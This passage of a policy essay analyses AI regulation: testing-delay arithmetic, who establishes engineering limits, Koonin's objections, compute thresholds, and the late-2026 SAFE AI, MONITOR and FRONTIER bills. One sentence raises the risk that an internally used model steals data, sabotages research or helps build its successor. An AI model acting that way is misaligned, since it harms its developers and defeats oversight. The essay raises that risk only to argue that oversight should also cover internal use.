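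Some arithmetic shows what a wait is worth. Suppose further testing takes *T* months and each month of delay loses benefits worth *B*. Let *p* be the chance that the model would cause a disaster of size *H*, and *d* the chance that the testing would reveal the danger. The wait is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *B* × *T*.

If the chance of disaster is 1% and a test catches half of all dangerous models, waiting three months for it is worthwhile only if the disaster would outweigh 600 months of benefits. A pandemic might be that harmful, unlike the failures of a badly designed homework assistant. If the test can't detect the danger, *d* is zero and the delay achieves nothing by this measure, however terrible the disaster. The formula leaves out one benefit of delay, the time it gives defenders to repair software before attackers get the model.

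The first version of another federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), weighed benefits against risks in much the same way. Its July 22 text would treat precautions as acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test avoids an endless search for proof, but it gives developers a reason to estimate the benefits generously. Most of the risk also falls on people other than the developer, who receives much of the benefit.

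A ban on release is also weak because a company can keep using an unreleased model internally, where the model may steal data, sabotage research or help build its successor. A burden of proof that applies only at the point of sale does not address these risks.

### Who says where the limit is

Many workable laws never mention compute, data or deployment, which is a problem for the third premise. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care. Such a duty sets no numerical threshold. A court would ask what a careful developer could have done with the methods available at the time, so it would take account of engineering limits that the legislators had never considered.

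A defender could say that the duty of care is therefore not a rule "without regard to" those limits. That reply saves the premise but leaves it as an objection to only the few rules that stay rigid when officials apply them, such as the EU's abandoned demand for data "free of errors".

Somebody still has to establish what the limits are. The companies know the most about them, but they gain if a regulator believes the limits are tighter than they are. Carmakers, for example, told California in the early 1960s that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices from outside suppliers, which would have made the controls compulsory sooner, and the carmakers then found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused them of agreeing not to compete on pollution controls, and they settled the case without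 admitting it.

The best evidence against a claimed limit is that someone else has overcome it. In late 1972, while the large American carmakers were asking for more time, Honda's new engine met the 1975 standards in an EPA test without a catalytic converter. The Americans objected that Honda's engine was small, so Honda modified a large Chevrolet to work the same way, and it passed too. In AI, the Allen Institute published Olmo 3's training data, which shows that secrecy about data is a choice, but not that a company could lawfully publish private or licensed data.

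If no competitor has tried a safeguard, an inspector can look at what the company itself has done. A firm that calls a safeguard impossible but has never assigned engineers to it has given little evidence for its claim. Budgets, abandoned prototypes and internal test results are better evidence than testimony written for a hearing, and employees can say whether managers stopped the work because it failed or because it was expensive. A mathematical proof is stronger still, if it covers what the law requires. For example, the proof that several kinds of fairness conflict with one another is a good defence against a law that demands all of them, but not against a law that demands only one.

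Competition creates another kind of limit, which disappears when the same rule binds every rival. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post that cites Reuters, that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company that waited three months alone would fall behind, but it would lose much of that disadvantage if all its rivals waited too. Regulators who look only at what firms do voluntarily will therefore underestimate what a law could require of them.

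A company may also ask for rules while trying to keep them light. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. This is a good reason not to let one developer define what is feasible, even one with a reputation for caution, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic misrepresented any technical limit.

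### Koonin's case against regulating development

The last step of the argument is to infer from a failed test that nobody can enforce the rule. That doesn't follow if companies obey the rule but it misses the risk. Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring, medicine or driving, but gives three reasons to doubt that they can restrain the development of ever more capable models.

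One issue is verification. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants that inspectors can find. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. Koonin argues that AI is harder to verify than either, because weights are files that anyone can copy in seconds, the methods are public and "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice".

He also expects countries to follow their own interests. Governments have repeatedly broken their promises on greenhouse gases, and they would be more tempted to cheat on AI because it brings military power as well as wealth. Other countries could not see whether a closed society was complying, as they could with an open one. Finally, the benefits of AI make restraint unpopular. Limits on nuclear weapons require few citizens to give anything up, whereas doctors, farmers and programmers all gain from better AI.

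Koonin would still require US developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them in confidence to a government body. He sees merit in bank examiners' continuous contact with banks and their power to require fixes early. But he notes that a bank can't operate without a charter and access to the central bank, while an AI laboratory could move abroad or publish its models' weights. He opposes requiring approval before release and would limit treaties to narrow matters such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons.

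Koonin is too pessimistic about verifying the largest training runs. He says that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines looks just like weather forecasting, but a model of that size, even trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, would not use enough compute to trigger the extra duties in the EU or California. Software can often recognise AI training from power use and network traffic, at least when nobody is trying to hide it. Rahman estimates that a developer would need $3.8 billion of hardware to conceal a run of 10^26 FLOP. Koonin's pessimism is better justified for what happens after a large run, because stolen or published weights are easy to copy and later developers need less compute to match the original model.

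Developers would also find it harder to escape a rule by moving abroad than their threats to leave suggest. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, the electricity to run them and paying customers, and few countries have all three. The EU already applies its AI Act to any provider that sells there, wherever it is based. Publishing the model's weights is an easier way to avoid a rule, but the developer then gives away its product, and a law can treat publication as a release.

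Supporters of binding limits also have a reply to the objection about rivalry with China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to distil from and less worth stealing. This is plausible for a modest slowdown, since followers rely on leaders' outputs and ideas. It becomes less plausible the longer a pause lasts, because Chinese laboratories also do their own research and could eventually take the lead.

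Medicines are a counterexample to Koonin's point about benefits. Almost everyone gains from new drugs, yet Americans have accepted compulsory approval for more than sixty years. There are also signs that support for restraint on AI is wider than he expected in June 2026. Lifland and colleagues mention a July open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make deliberate pacing possible. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. We can't tell from either whether the support would last through years of forgone benefits.

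Koonin's obstacles come from borders and politics, so they would hamper a rule equally whether or not its drafters understood the engineering, and they don't support the third premise. They do limit what a national law can achieve, though how much is a factual question about how quickly dangerous models will spread. Domestic rules can cover most of the danger if a few American companies build the most dangerous models for years to come, but Koonin's emphasis on defences makes more sense if equally dangerous models are available everywhere within months.

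### Rules that build the limits in

A compute threshold that only triggers an examination does not have to measure risk, but the examiner must be competent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a check before release is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the federal body responsible for it. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) gives CAISI's annual budget as $15 million and proposes raising it to $100 million. If CAISI spent its whole budget on examining about five frontier laboratories, the increase would raise spending per laboratory from about $3 million to $20 million.

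Legislators can also require regular updates, though the details of the requirement may defeat its purpose. The July text of the FRONTIER Act set its threshold at 10^26 operations and required officials to review it at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms. But it allowed them only to raise the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations at one review can be matched with 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. If it falls sixteenfold a year, the figure is 4 × 10^23. In both cases the later model would fall below the threshold, and officials could not lower the threshold to cover it.

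Some supporters of the bill would rather rely on verifiers to keep their methods current than keep updating the rules. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, says that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work. He wants competing private verifiers who are accountable for results. Under the July text, a verifier had to explain how its methods would keep pace, and could lose its licence if those methods became obsolete or if models it had passed proved unsafe. However, developers could choose the most lenient verifier, as banks once shopped for credit ratings, and a verifier may lose its licence only after a catastrophe.

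Another approach is to regulate the company instead of the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that models are a poor target for rules because products now combine several models with other software, and that use-based rules can be just as burdensome. Duties on the company can cover security, internal use and whistleblowers, and they still apply when it replaces a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that companies should have to publish and apply a safety framework.

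Choosing which companies to cover is difficult. Under the July text, a developer was "large" only if it had $50 million in revenue, $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and a model above the compute threshold. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue would have escaped the main duties. Each company also writes its own framework, so a careless company can write a weak one and still comply.

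Clauses that require the "state of the art", or whatever is "technically feasible", become stricter as methods improve, so a court can reject a safeguard that was adequate three years ago. But they can discourage progress, because a firm that demonstrates a better method raises the standard for itself. They also excuse a dangerous product when the whole industry's methods are poor. A legislator who uses such a clause for a serious hazard should pair it with a power to stop the product.

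Approval for stated conditions of use works well for a driverless car that stays on mapped streets. It is less reliable when users control the conditions. American doctors often prescribe approved drugs for unapproved purposes, and nothing physically stops a recruiter from asking a general chatbot to rank applicants. The approach suits products whose maker can switch off the forbidden uses, but when a model's weights are open, that control passes to whoever downloads them.

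Monitoring after release addresses problems that nobody could predict, and it lets a regulator grant a cautious permission first and widen it later. Like staged release, it fails when the provider can't withdraw the product or when even one failure would be unacceptable.

### The federal proposals of late 2026

Three bills in Congress combine several of these designs. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The others are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the checking and what a model has to meet:

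| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers |
| What a model must have before release | Compliance with government safety standards | A licence | No binding federal safety standard to meet |

The MONITOR Act most plainly puts the burden of proof on the developer, since a model without approval stays off the market. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. The SAFE AI Act goes further in one respect, because its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which closes the gap left by a ban on sales alone. It also requires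 the most from the government, which would have to recruit evaluators good enough to work alongside the developers' own staff.

One clause of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Compute would then be something the law restricts as well as a constraint it has to respect. Hashim and colleagues think this clause and another on human oversight would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

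Inputs such as chips are easier to count than capabilities, whose measured growth depends partly on the tester's token budget. But a cap on compute would still allow considerable progress through better methods. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these are equivalent to a 13.5-fold annual increase in compute, or about 3.8 doublings. If CAISI froze training compute and methods kept improving at the same rate, 1.6 doublings a year would remain. Methods might improve more slowly, because researchers need compute for experiments, or faster, if AI took over more of the research. A strict cap would also give companies a much stronger reason to hide training runs than a reporting duty does.

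The SAFE AI Act's main problem is timing. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of its measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, which would be July 2028 even if that happened on January 1, 2027. Some delay is unavoidable if the government has to write standards and hire people first. The EU set its deadlines before it had standards and then had to postpone the deadlines. Congress could reduce the harm from waiting by starting with duties that need no new science, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

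Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has set a much earlier deadline, giving frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Companies can hire auditors quickly, but a useful audit needs a good standard. New York City's hiring law left auditors to decide what evidence to collect, and a hurried federal scheme could repeat that mistake.

None of the three bills would now override stronger state laws, a recent change. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged a predecessor of the FRONTIER Act to be the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance, because it would have overridden so many state rules. Developers would prefer one national standard, and fifty different ones would be expensive to follow. But state laws can help show whether a claimed engineering limit is real. When California set stricter exhaust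 limits than the rest of the country for 1975, carmakers met them there, which made it harder to argue that they could not do so elsewhere.
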